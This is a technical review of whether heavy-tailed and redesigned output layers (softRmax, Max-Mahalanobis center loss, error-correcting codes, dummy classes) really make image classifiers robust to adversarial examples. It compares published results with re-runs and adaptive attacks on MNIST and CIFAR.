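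Even with this handicap, extra attack steps cut softRmax's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than half at the smaller budget. It fell from 44.25% with ten steps to 31.03%, 25.26%, 21.68% and finally 19.91% with 100, according to a graph in *Sensitivities and where to find them* (Wang, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that reprints the experiments. Softmax's accuracy fell from 10.39% to 1.11% over the same range.

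Wang and Loog describe these accuracies as having stabilised. This is true for the larger budget, where softRmax stayed between 17.78% and 18.67%, but with the smaller budget its accuracy still fell by almost two points at the last increase in attack length. With the longest attack, tripling the budget lowered softRmax's accuracy by only 2.1 points, from 19.91% to 17.78%. The larger budget includes every adversarial image in the smaller one and should include many more, so a working attack would normally lower accuracy much further.

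### The average-sample attack

Wang and Loog devised the average-sample attack to separate the effect of the tail from that of a wider margin. If $\bar{x}_k$ is the average of all images of class $k$, the attack changes an image of class $y$ towards a target class $t$ by

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar{x}_t - \bar{x}_y)$$

To turn a 3 into an 8, the attack brightens the pixels that are brighter in the average 8 than in the average 3 and darkens those that are darker.

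They compared it on MNIST with a targeted gradient attack and with the same gradient attack computed on a substitute network. Each attack tried to turn every digit into each of the other nine. Averaged over the ten digits, the accuracies were:

| Attack | softmax | softRmax |
|---|---|---|
| White-box gradient | 10.94% | 52.02% |
| Substitute network | 33.36% | 62.59% |
| Average-sample | 24.99% | 47.80% |

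The average-sample attack, which uses a fixed direction, reduced softRmax's accuracy more than the gradient attack did on eight digits. The difference was largest for the digit 3, where accuracy was 37.77% under the average-sample attack and 51.73% under the gradient attack. The substitute attack was weaker on average than the white-box attack, and Wang and Loog take this as ruling out gradient obfuscation. On the digit 2, however, the substitute attack was stronger, leaving 50.42% accuracy compared with 54.00% under the white-box attack.

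Under softRmax, a targeted attack can be diverted into the tail in the same way as the untargeted attacks discussed earlier. Ingendaa assumes that it can't be, because it aims at a particular class. Take ten classes, with the correct logit at 1.1 and the others at 0. The probability of a wrong class $t$ is tiny because the logits are so close to the correct target, and the quickest way to raise it is to move away from that target in any direction. The gradient of $\log p_t$ therefore mostly points outward, raising the correct logit about 20 times as fast as the logit of class $t$. A small step along it raises both the probability of class $t$ and the logit margin.

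The last row of the table is better evidence for a wider margin, because both networks faced the same gradient-free changes and softRmax kept almost twice the accuracy. But the test covered only one direction per pair of classes on one easy data set, and the baseline was weak, with a clean accuracy of 96.80% on MNIST. Ingendaa's re-run had the opposite result.

### The magnitude-margin ratio

For direct evidence about the boundary, Wang and Loog compare how much an attack can change the logit margin with how large the margin is. In a linear model with $n$ inputs, where the gradient has average size $m$, a change of $\varepsilon$ per pixel can shift the logit margin $M$ by about $\varepsilon m n$. The attack succeeds when the ratio

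$$r \approx \frac{\varepsilon m n}{M}$$

reaches 1. Since $\varepsilon$ and $n$ are the same for both networks, they drop them and call $R = m/M$ the magnitude-margin ratio. A lower value should mean a larger input margin. Rescaling the logits leaves it unchanged.

Their histograms over the test images show lower ratios $R$ for softRmax than for softmax on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If the networks were linear, this would prove that softRmax has larger input margins, because the distance to the boundary in the $\ell_\infty$ norm would be exactly $1/(nR)$. In a deep network, $R$ depends on the slope at the image itself, so it can be low even when there is a steep drop a short distance away. The flexible network described earlier, whose logits stay at the correct target until the class switches abruptly, would have a ratio near zero on images that are very easy to attack. softRmax encourages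 such flat regions, since its loss is lowest when all images of a class have the same logits.

### The re-run

Ingendaa followed the published settings where possible and added Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The main departure was on CIFAR-10. Training VGG16 from random weights caused problems with both output functions, so Ingendaa started from weights already fitted to ImageNet. The accuracies in per cent were:

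| Data | Output function | Clean | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.3 | BIM, 0.1 | BIM, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | softmax | 98.95 | 96.48 | 82.23 | 92.25 | 43.77 |
| | softRmax | 99.14 | 95.91 | 88.41 | 59.32 | 12.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | softmax | 97.30 | 36.71 | 15.54 | 47.46 | 6.89 |
| | softRmax | 94.61 | 60.30 | 39.59 | 63.53 | 28.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | softmax | 88.22 | 25.57 | 20.18 | 6.32 | 0.60 |
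| | softRmax | 88.68 | 59.92 | 47.20 | 50.97 | 21.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | softmax | 57.67 | 11.30 | 7.81 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| | softRmax | 56.70 | 17.98 | 10.97 | 8.96 | 2.72 |

The CIFAR results closely match the 2022 ones. On CIFAR-100, the BIM figures agree to within a percentage point, and on CIFAR-10 the gain is larger than before despite the different starting weights. The difference under BIM is therefore reproducible.

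On MNIST, the gain under BIM reversed. At the smaller budget, Ingendaa's softmax network kept 92.25% accuracy and the softRmax network 59.32%, whereas the 2022 figures were 53.49% and 69.73%. A different pixel scale alone cannot explain this, because it would move both networks in the same direction, but softmax gained 39 points while softRmax lost 10. Ingendaa's softmax network was also better trained, with clean accuracy two points higher, so the 2022 gain on MNIST may be due in large part to a weak baseline. Neither study reports how much results varied across repeated training runs, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

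Some of the clean accuracies are uncertain. Ingendaa's description of the setup lists CIFAR-10 accuracies of 85.27% for softmax and 84.69% for softRmax, about three to four points lower than the results table. The 97.30% on Fashion-MNIST is suspiciously high for an architecture taken from an online notebook with a stated accuracy of 93%.

Ingendaa also ran BIM on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget with 50 steps instead of ten. softRmax's accuracy fell from 50.97% to 26.28%, and softmax's from 6.32% to 0.57%. Ingendaa considers the remaining gap strong evidence against gradient obfuscation. But the extra steps nearly halved softRmax's accuracy, and without a run of more than 50 steps, we can't tell whether it would have fallen further.

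The targeted attacks separate the two output functions much less once they stop using softRmax's gradient. The budgets were 0.5 for the greyscale sets and 0.3 for CIFAR. Each cell gives the accuracy of softmax first and softRmax second:

| Data | White-box gradient | Substitute network | Average-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 58.17 / 82.52 | 84.05 / 85.50 | 92.73 / 82.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.70 / 42.24 | 62.10 / 59.40 | 78.66 / 74.03 |
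| CIFAR-10 | 12.30 / 50.57 | 44.09 / 41.18 | 82.03 / 82.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.21 / 15.88 | 13.70 / 14.49 | 47.72 / 48.29 |

On CIFAR-10, softRmax was 38 points more accurate than softmax under the white-box attack but 3 points less accurate under the substitute attack. The substitute attack reduced softRmax's accuracy to 41.18%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 50.57%. The substitute attack was also more damaging to softRmax on CIFAR-100, by a smaller margin, but it was not more damaging to softmax on either dataset. An attacker with full access to the softRmax network could also have used the substitute's images, so softRmax's true white-box accuracy at this budget must be below 50.57%.

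Images computed on the substitute network fooled softRmax more often than images computed on softRmax itself. Wang and Loog's description didn't specify the substitute's output function, and Ingendaa chose a third one, called "conservative softmax monotone" in their code. A poor match between the networks doesn't explain the result, since it would weaken the substitute attack.

The near-equal results for the average-sample attack on CIFAR are less informative because the attack hardly affected either network. It moves an image towards the average of a class, and averaging photographs of dogs or lorries produces a blur. On MNIST, where the average image looks like a digit, the attack did noticeably more damage to softRmax. The 2022 budget for these attacks is unknown, so the two sets of MNIST figures aren't directly comparable, but a wider margin for softRmax should have shown up in both.

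### DeepFool and the Boundary Attack

The tests with FGSM and BIM limit how much the attack can change the input and measure how often it succeeds. Ingendaa added two attacks that look for the smallest change that alters the prediction. If they need a larger change, that suggests the network is more robust, provided the attacks are good at finding small changes.

DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary from the logits. If $M(x)$ is the gap between the predicted class and a rival, and the network were linear, the boundary would be at a Euclidean distance of

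$$\frac{M(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x M(x) \rVert}$$

DeepFool moves the estimated distance towards the nearest rival class, makes a new estimate, and repeats until the prediction changes. The table gives the average length of the change as a fraction of the length of the image, and the ratio between the two networks. The last column gives the same ratio for the mean squared change per pixel. All ratios here come from Ingendaa's raw values because some of the percentages printed in the thesis are wrong, such as the figure of more than 20,000% for softRmax's advantage on CIFAR-100.

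| Data | softmax | softRmax | Ratio | Ratio of squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3 and 7 | 0.163 | 0.213 | 1.31 | 1.83 |
| MNIST | 0.153 | 0.193 | 1.26 | 2.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0441 | 0.0507 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0156 | 0.0799 | 5.12 | 31.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0135 | 0.247 | 18.3 | 21.3 |

SoftRmax resisted DeepFool better than softmax did on every data set, and much better on CIFAR. DeepFool worked on the raw logits, so the softRmax loss could not have misdirected it. It also could not have encountered the flat output that probably stopped it on the squashed networks of Tuna and colleagues. The difference must come from the weights the networks learned.

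That difference could come from a wider margin or from a flatter slope around each image. Suppose an image has a logit margin of 1 and a slope of 0.1, but the slope steepens so sharply that the boundary is only 1 away. DeepFool will jump a distance of 10, find that the prediction has changed, and report a change ten times larger than necessary. The step counts fit the flatter-slope explanation. On CIFAR-100, DeepFool needed an average of 3.28 steps for softRmax and 4.18 for softmax, yet its changes were 18 times as large for softRmax. Searching along the line between the original and altered images for the point where the prediction flips would have tested this with little computation, but Ingendaa doesn't report such a search.

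The formula also shows that DeepFool and the magnitude-margin ratio are not independent evidence. DeepFool first estimates the distance to the decision boundary as the logit margin divided by the local slope, and the ratio is the reciprocal of that estimate. A network that is flat around its images will look robust by both measures, no matter how close the boundary is.

The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class, so a flat slope doesn't mislead it. Ingendaa ran it on 500 images from each greyscale set, at an average of 45,000 to 51,000 steps per image:

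| Data | softmax | softRmax | Ratio | Ratio of squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3 and 7 | 0.239 | 0.103 | 0.43 | 1.79 |
| MNIST | 0.132 | 0.104 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0426 | 0.0461 | 1.08 | 0.96 |

The two measures disagree on MNIST 3 and 7 and on Fashion-MNIST. On the full MNIST set, softmax does better on both, and the results suggest that DeepFool overestimated softRmax's margins. The size of the change in any adversarial image is an upper limit on the input margin, so the smaller change is the closer estimate. For softRmax, the changes averaged 0.104 with the Boundary Attack and 0.193 with DeepFool. For softmax, they averaged 0.132 and 0.153. The samples differ because Ingendaa used all 10,000 test images for DeepFool, but the difference between the attacks is large enough to reverse the ranking of the two networks.

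BIM, the average-sample attack and the Boundary Attack all did more damage to softRmax than to softmax on Ingendaa's MNIST networks. Ingendaa couldn't complete the Boundary Attack on either CIFAR set because colour images needed many more steps and each step took longer. SoftRmax's largest gains under DeepFool and BIM were on CIFAR, where nobody has tested it with a decision-based attack.

### A real defence or a misdirected attack?

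Wang and Loog attribute the gain to both the polynomial tail, which they consider a genuine defence, and a wider margin. Since none of the black-box attacks showed a benefit, Ingendaa's thesis concludes that the tail is the main cause and that the supposed wider margin doesn't seem to help.

Ingendaa concedes that the black-box results fail the 2022 paper's test for gradient obfuscation, but still rejects obfuscation as a cause, citing the 50-step attack and the theory of the function's heavy tail. He recommends softRmax where robustness against white-box attacks matters and leaves the black-box case open. But a white-box attacker can also run every black-box attack, so softRmax can't be considered secure against white-box attackers while the black-box case is open.

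The evidence fits a misdirected attack better than a wider margin. Misdirection explains why substitute images do more damage than white-box images on CIFAR, why a fixed direction does more damage than the gradient on eight digits, and why accuracy falls so much when BIM takes more steps. A wider margin explains none of these results, but it could exist alongside the misdirection, and the 2022 average-sample result and the DeepFool results on CIFAR are consistent with that. One common sign of masking is absent, since ten steps of BIM did more damage to softRmax than one step of FGSM in every 2022 comparison.

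Neither study reports results for AutoAttack or for PGD on a logit-margin loss, either of which would largely settle the question. Croce and Hein write that relying on PGD, or on weaker versions of it such as FGSM, is a common cause of poor evaluations. A BIM attack without restarts is one of those weaker versions. No later study appears to have tested softRmax or a Student-t output function with stronger attacks.

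Wang suggests using other polynomial distributions to control how quickly predictions return to chance, but no one has compared different tail exponents under attack. If the gain under BIM changed with the exponent while the results of a logit-based attack stayed the same, the tail's only effect would be to misdirect BIM.

An attack designed for a similar problem already exists. *Generative Robust Classification (2022)* compares softmax with a generative classifier, which computes a separate score for each class, and avoids attacking the latter through cross-entropy because earlier work had found this suboptimal. It runs one attack for each wrong class, maximising that class's score, and keeps the altered image with the highest wrong score. For softRmax, the equivalent is to minimise the distance $\lVert z - e_k \rVert$ to the target of each wrong class $k$ in turn. Moving the logits a fraction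 $a$ of the way to $e_k$ changes the gap between the correct class and class $k$ from $z_y - z_k$ to

$$(1-a)(z_y - z_k) - a$$

This is smaller than the original gap for every correctly classified image, however far into the tail its logits are. With ten classes, the attack would take nine PGD runs per image.

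## Did other redesigned output layers survive attacks built for them?

The redesigned output layers that researchers later attacked with methods built for them all lost much or all of the robustness first claimed for them. These were Openmax, the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, error-correcting output codes and a 2024 defence based on dummy classes. None of the four has a heavy tail, as softRmax does, but the Max-Mahalanobis center loss trains a network in much the same way as softRmax. Networks trained with that loss saw their accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fall from about 24% to under 0.5%.

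### Openmax

Bendale and Boult designed Openmax so that a trained network could reject images of objects outside its training classes. It replaces softmax after training. For each class, it stores the average logit vector of the correctly classified training images. It compares a new image's logits with these averages and divides the probability among the known classes and one extra class, "unknown". Bendale and Boult also reported that Openmax corrected or rejected many adversarial images. However, they had made those images by attacking the softmax version of the network, so the attack was not built for Openmax.

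Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, attacked Openmax itself. Their attack picks a target logit vector $t$ and changes the image $x$ step by step to reduce

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert t - z(x) \rVert^2$$

until the classifier predicts the wanted class or 500 steps have passed. They tried two kinds of target. The first has a logit of 100 for the wanted class and $-100$ for every other class, which makes softmax practically certain. The second is the average logit vector that Openmax stores for the wanted class. They used eight ImageNet photographs and aimed each one at all 999 wrong classes. The average success rates were:

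| Target | softmax | Openmax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for the wanted class, −100 for the rest | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| Average logits of the wanted class | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Openmax looks more robust than softmax against the first target, and for one photograph, of a marmot, the attack reached only 64.5% of the classes. This advantage disappears with the second target. The likely reason is that no real image has the first target's logits of 100 and $-100$. An image altered to approach them may give the wanted class the highest logit but still be so far from that class's average that Openmax labels it unknown. The second target moves the image directly towards that average. The altered images scored about the same for visual similarity to the originals as those that fooled softmax.

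The experiment doesn't give a robust accuracy, because it used only eight photographs and the attack had no fixed budget. It does show that a distance-based output function can stop an attack that pushes the logits to extremes but still fail against one that aims for a class's typical logits. The untested attack on softRmax proposed above uses the same principle, since it minimises the distance to the target of each wrong class.

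### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, removed softmax from training altogether. They choose a centre $\mu_i$ for each class before training and never move it. The centres all have length 10 and point as far away from each other as possible: three centres form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. The Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss pulls the features $h$ of each image towards the centre of its class $y$:

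$$L_{\mathrm{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h - \mu_y \rVert^2$$

The network then predicts the class with the nearest centre.

Pang and colleagues start from the finding that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. Softmax cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so the features of a class can scatter widely. The MMC loss packs them tightly around a point, which Pang and colleagues expect will give each image enough neighbours for robust learning. They prove that feature density rises as the loss approaches zero. But the proof concerns distances between features, and the MMC loss doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers, so dense features don't guarantee a large input margin.

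Since all centres have the same length, the nearest one has the largest $\mu_i \cdot h$, so the prediction rule is that of an ordinary linear last layer with fixed weights and no biases. Any gain in robustness must therefore come from the effect of the loss on the earlier layers.

Pang and colleagues compared several losses on CIFAR-10 with the same network design and no adversarial training. These are the accuracies in per cent under 50 steps of untargeted PGD:

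| Training loss | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with softmax | 92.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Cross-entropy with softmax, fixed centres | 92.4 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| MMC | 92.7 | 24.8 | 17.5 |

The second and fourth rows use the same type of centres but differ in whether training includes softmax, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of softmax. Removing it seems to add 15 points of accuracy under attack at the usual budget, without reducing clean accuracy.

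Some of their other results should have raised doubts. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a network, succeeded against the MMC network with changes of average Euclidean length 0.17. A change of 8/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74, about ten times as long. The comparison isn't exact, because a short change can still exceed 8/255 at a few pixels, but the Carlini-Wagner result is hard to reconcile with a quarter of the images resisting PGD.

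To show that their defense did not mask gradients, Pang and colleagues relied partly on SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. As they increased the number of samples per estimate from 128 to 8,192, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, closer to the white-box figure. However, SPSA estimated the gradient of the same loss that PGD followed. If that loss leads attacks in the wrong direction, both will fail, and their similar results would be weak evidence that the model is robust.

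### How the center loss failed

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose the MMC loss to represent the many defences that replace softmax cross-entropy. They began with the class scores, which the network computes as negative distances to the centres before applying softmax. The largest score was usually near 0 and the others near $-200$. The geometry explains these numbers. With ten classes, the squared distance between any two centres is

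$$2 \cdot 10^2 \cdot \frac{10}{9} \approx 222$$

so an image whose features reach their centre has a score of 0 for its own class and $-222$ for each of the others. A gap this large rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero in single precision, so a cross-entropy attack on such an image cannot move.

Defensive distillation had failed because of the same fault. Tramèr and colleagues tried the repair that had worked there, dividing the scores by a large constant, but accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. This may be because of how the centres are arranged. As in the squared-error networks of Hu and colleagues, cross-entropy pushes an image at its own centre towards all nine wrong classes at once. The centres add up to zero, so the combined push points to the origin, which is equally far from every centre.

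They then attacked the prediction rule directly. For each wrong class $i$ in turn, they ran an attack that minimises

$$\lVert h - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

and counted the image as fooled if any of these attacks succeeded. Accuracy dropped below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031, which is 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the original paper has no analysis of adaptive attacks and that its PGD attack maximised cross-entropy, but Pang and colleagues describe attacks adapted to their loss. The figures in the table above come from one of these attacks, which maximises $\lVert h - \mu_y \rVert^2$, the squared distance from the correct centre. That loss doesn't saturate, but it has the same weakness as the softRmax loss, because features can move away from their own centre without approaching another.

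Pang and colleagues had already tested their defence against the loss that later broke it. Their targeted attack minimises the distance to a wrong centre, and it left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. The later attack by Tramèr and colleagues seems to differ mainly in trying every wrong class. An attack with one target per image fails if that class is hard to reach, even when another wrong class is close by. Differences in step size or the number of steps may also have contributed to the different results.

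Two earlier results fit this account. A CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues withstood Croce and Hein's cross-entropy attack but not their logit-ratio attack, which looks like the same failure. Hu and colleagues' squared-error networks, which used the same arrangement of targets, also fell to zero accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget.

The MMC loss may still have widened the margins slightly. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed changes of average length 0.17 to fool the MMC network and 0.07 to fool the softmax network. The version Pang and colleagues used compares the distance to the correct centre with the distance to the nearest wrong one, which gives the attack a useful direction for changing the input. If the margins did widen, the increase is too small to matter at 8/255.

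### Error-correcting output codes

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, borrow from the theory of sending messages over noisy channels. They give each class a codeword, a list of $N$ bits with values 1 or $-1$. The network has one output per bit and squashes each output separately with tanh. A decoder then compares the squashed outputs with the codewords $C_k$:

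$$p_k = \frac{\max\left(\tanh(z) \cdot C_k,\, 0\right)}{\sum_{i} \max\left(\tanh(z) \cdot C_i,\, 0\right)}$$

Suppose four classes have the codewords $(1,1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1,-1)$, $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,-1,1)$, and the squashed outputs are $(0.9, 0.8, -0.9, -0.7)$. The dot products are 0.1, $-0.1$, 3.3 and 0.3, so the third class gets a probability of 0.89.

Verma and Swami have two reasons for expecting robustness. The first is that softmax gives an uncertain prediction only where two logits are almost equal, so changing one logit can turn a confident correct prediction into a confident wrong one. For example, if two classes have logits $(6, -6)$ and an attack raises the second logit to 8, softmax gives the second class a probability of 0.88. If the network instead squashes each logit to between 0 and 1 and divides each result by their sum, the second class gets 0.5005. The prediction is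 wrong in both cases, so replacing softmax makes no difference to robust accuracy in this example.

Second, the codewords are far apart. Verma and Swami take them from Hadamard matrices, whose rows differ from one another in half their positions. With 32 bits, an attacker who flips bits one at a time must flip nine of the 16 that separate two classes. The usual targets, which have a single 1 for the correct class, differ in only two positions. To stop a single change from flipping many bits together, Verma and Swami divide the bits among several networks that share no weights. They assume that the logits of all their models respond about equally strongly to changes in the pixels, and report observing this on several data sets. This assumption is the weak point of the argument because, as with the magnitude-margin ratio, the slope at an image can misrepresent the distance to the boundary.

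Their CIFAR-10 results show the contribution of each part. All accuracies are in per cent, and the last network is the Mądry group's, which had adversarial training:

| Output layer | Networks | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | one | 86.4 | 7.0 |
| Separately squashed, no code | one | 86.5 | 6.0 |
| 16-bit code | one | 86.6 | 9.9 |
| Separately squashed, no code | several | 87.7 | 10.0 |
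| 16-bit code | several | 88.8 | 51.5 |
| 32-bit code | several | 89.1 | 57.4 |
| Softmax, adversarially trained | one | 87.1 | 47.0 |

Replacing softmax with a function that squashes each output separately made no useful difference, as the two-class example suggests. Verma and Swami saw a large gain only when they combined a code with several networks. That combination outperformed adversarial training with far fewer parameters.

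They also argued that the robustness was genuine and not a result of gradient masking, citing as crucial evidence the steep drop in MNIST accuracy at a budget of about 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same graph. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel grey, which makes all images identical and reduces any classifier to about 10% accuracy. The coded networks still had nearly 40% accuracy, so the attack must have missed many adversarial images.

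The cause was a numerically very unstable sequence of operations in the code. After squashing each output, the program combined the bits, took a logarithm and applied softmax, and the cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. Verma and Swami had pointed out that their networks use only standard components, but standard components can still make the gradient unreliable when applied in a bad order.

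Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 20% at a budget of 0.031. They then ran a separate attack targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per class, and kept any adversarial image that appeared during the 100 steps, even if a later step lost it. These changes reduced accuracy to below 5%, compared with the 57% first reported.

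The squashed networks of Tuna and colleagues appeared two years after this result, and nobody seems to have tried the same repair on them.

### Three layers with weaker tests

Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, also measure the distance from the features to a centre $c_k$ for each class. They score each class with a Gaussian function:

$$\kappa_k = e^{-\lVert h - c_k \rVert^2}$$

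They do not divide these scores by their sum, so an image far from every centre has a score near zero for every class. Confidence can therefore fall with distance even without a heavy tail. Dividing by the sum would give softmax on the negative squared distances, and confidence would still rise far from the data.

Hess and colleagues start from a trained network, set each centre to the average features of its class, and train further to bring the features closer to their centres. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the number of images on which a one-pixel attack succeeded by a factor of 2.7 to 6.8. The attack can change only one pixel, but by any amount, so robustness to it is weak evidence of robustness to attacks that change all the pixels slightly. The attack also normally uses the model's confidence to guide its search, and the Gaussian score alters that confidence, so part of the reduction may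 be due to the search missing changes that would have worked. Hess and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change needed to alter a prediction, but the bound shrinks as the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers grows, and their training doesn't limit that constant. They describe the paper's contribution as mainly theoretical.

*Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) describes the GCCS loss, which trains a network until its outputs fit the Gaussian assumption behind softmax. Wang and Loog found that assumption doubtful and replaced it in softRmax. For each batch of training images, the GCCS method computes the mean and covariance of each class's outputs and penalises any difference from a Gaussian centred on a multiple of the unit vector $e_i$. It adds a penalty based on kurtosis, a measure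 of how heavy the tails are, because matching the mean and covariance alone controls the tails poorly in small batches.

Ali and colleagues claim that GCCS is more robust than conventional adversarial training and needs little more computation than ordinary training. They tested it with six standard attacks, including FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and SPSA, but not with AutoAttack. Verma and Swami also claimed that their codes were more robust than adversarial training after testing them with PGD and several other attacks, but that claim did not hold up.

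Xu, Li and Yang (2021), in *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the classes' weight vectors in the last layer at right angles to one another. All entries have the same absolute value, so every feature counts equally. Apart from scaling, these vectors are Verma and Swami's Hadamard codewords. Xu and colleagues report good robustness after training on clean images alone, and greater robustness when they add adversarial images to the training set.

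Tramèr and colleagues tested none of these three, and GCCS and the orthogonal classifier were published after their study. It is unclear whether anyone else has attacked them adaptively. Each has a simple prediction rule that an attacker could target directly, so the test would take little effort.

### Dummy classes

By 2024, researchers routinely tested defences with AutoAttack, so a failure like that of the MMC loss was less likely to go unnoticed. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Yanyun Wang, Li Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a dummy-class defence that did well under AutoAttack but turned out to be much weaker than that result suggested.

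For a problem with $K$ classes, the defence doubles the last layer to $2K$ logits, so that each class $y$ has a dummy partner, class $y + K$. Training uses perturbed images, as in adversarial training, but guides clean images mainly towards $y$ and perturbed images mainly towards the dummy. After training, the classifier counts a prediction of the dummy as a prediction of $y$. Requiring a network to treat clean and perturbed images alike usually lowers its accuracy on clean images, and the defence is meant to remove that requirement.

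Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found a mismatch between this classifier and the usual attacks. Most attacks try to make any other logit exceed $z_y$, the logit of the correct class. The dummy's logit is the easiest to raise because the network was trained to send perturbed images there. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5, its dummy 4 and the highest-scoring wrong class 2, and an attack changes these to 3, 6 and 2. The attack has succeeded by the usual criterion, but the classifier converts the dummy back to the correct class and answers correctly. The real margin, which is the larger of the first two logits minus the third, has grown from 3 to 4.

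A successful attack has to satisfy

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i$$

DAWA therefore pushes down the correct class and its dummy together. It maximises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses,

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

where $\tilde z$ are the logits after the rescaling introduced by Yu and Xu, and $c$ controls how sharply the weight shifts. The attack concentrates on whichever of the two logits is larger. A longer version also aims at each wrong class.

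Yu and colleagues tested the defence on top of three kinds of adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Data | Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 88.81 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.65 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 89.51 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
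| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 70.71 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 56.73 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 72.29 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

The first row shows the largest drop, from 58.61% to 29.52%. A graph in the same paper shows a similar drop for this model, from 56.80% to 26.42%. DAWA reduced the model's accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. The remaining accuracy is still well above zero, presumably because the model was adversarially trained.

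Attacking the logits worked against distillation and the codes, but here it was less effective than attacking the cross-entropy loss. With 100 steps, the first model kept 73.03% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner loss and 62.71% under PGD on cross-entropy. Raising the largest logit other than $z_y$ improves the attacker's score on the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, but that logit is usually the dummy's. A loss on the logits helps the attacker only if it matches the rule that turns logits into a prediction.

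### How far this bears on heavy-tailed functions

In all four cases, the first attack either had no usable gradient or could improve its objective without getting closer to a wrong prediction. The successful attacks used objectives based on the prediction rule, and most tried every wrong class. The same approach works for softRmax, t-softmax and HarMax without modification, because all three predict the class with the nearest centre.

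Of the defences that researchers have re-tested, the MMC loss is the most similar to softRmax. Both act like squared error near targets with the same geometry, and both can divert an attack that tries to increase the loss. Their reported robustness is also similar. The MMC network had 24.8% accuracy after 50 attack steps at 8/255, and Ingendaa's softRmax network had 26.28% after 50 steps at a budget of probably about 6/255. If softRmax behaves like the MMC loss, an attack aimed at the centres of the wrong classes would reduce its 26.28% accuracy to almost zero.

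SoftRmax differs from MMC in two ways that could matter. Its loss levels off far from the target, so the images it fits worst have less influence on training. Its targets are also only 1.4 apart, compared with 14.9 for MMC, so softmax applied to its logits doesn't saturate as it did with the MMC scores. These differences affect which attacks fail and how training proceeds, but neither is an obvious source of larger input margins.

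The other failures are weaker evidence. The error-correcting codes failed partly because of a chain of unstable operations that softRmax doesn't have, and the dummy-class result depends on extra classes. These failures are evidence of how often new output layers look stronger than they are, but biased evidence, because researchers tend to re-test the defences they already suspect. None of the output layers in the group is closely related to tempered softmax or sparsemax.

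The re-evaluations don't rule out a small benefit. They allowed perturbations of up to about 8/255, at which networks without adversarial training rarely keep any accuracy. Hu and colleagues measured gains of one to five points for squared error, but at 2/255. A heavy-tailed function could have an advantage of that size and still fail every test described here.

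## Does the output layer matter in networks trained to be robust?

The output layer matters only slightly in networks trained to be robust. In adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, changing the last layer or the loss computed from it has added less than two percentage points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and sometimes nothing. Adversarial training adds about 47 points. Some changes to the output layer added five points or more under PGD, but those gains either shrank under a better attack or were not tested against one.

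### Where the output function enters adversarial training

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem. An attack searches for the worst change to each training image, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the result:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L_T(\theta;\, x, x^*, y)\right], \qquad x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \leq \varepsilon} L_A(x', y;\, \theta)$$

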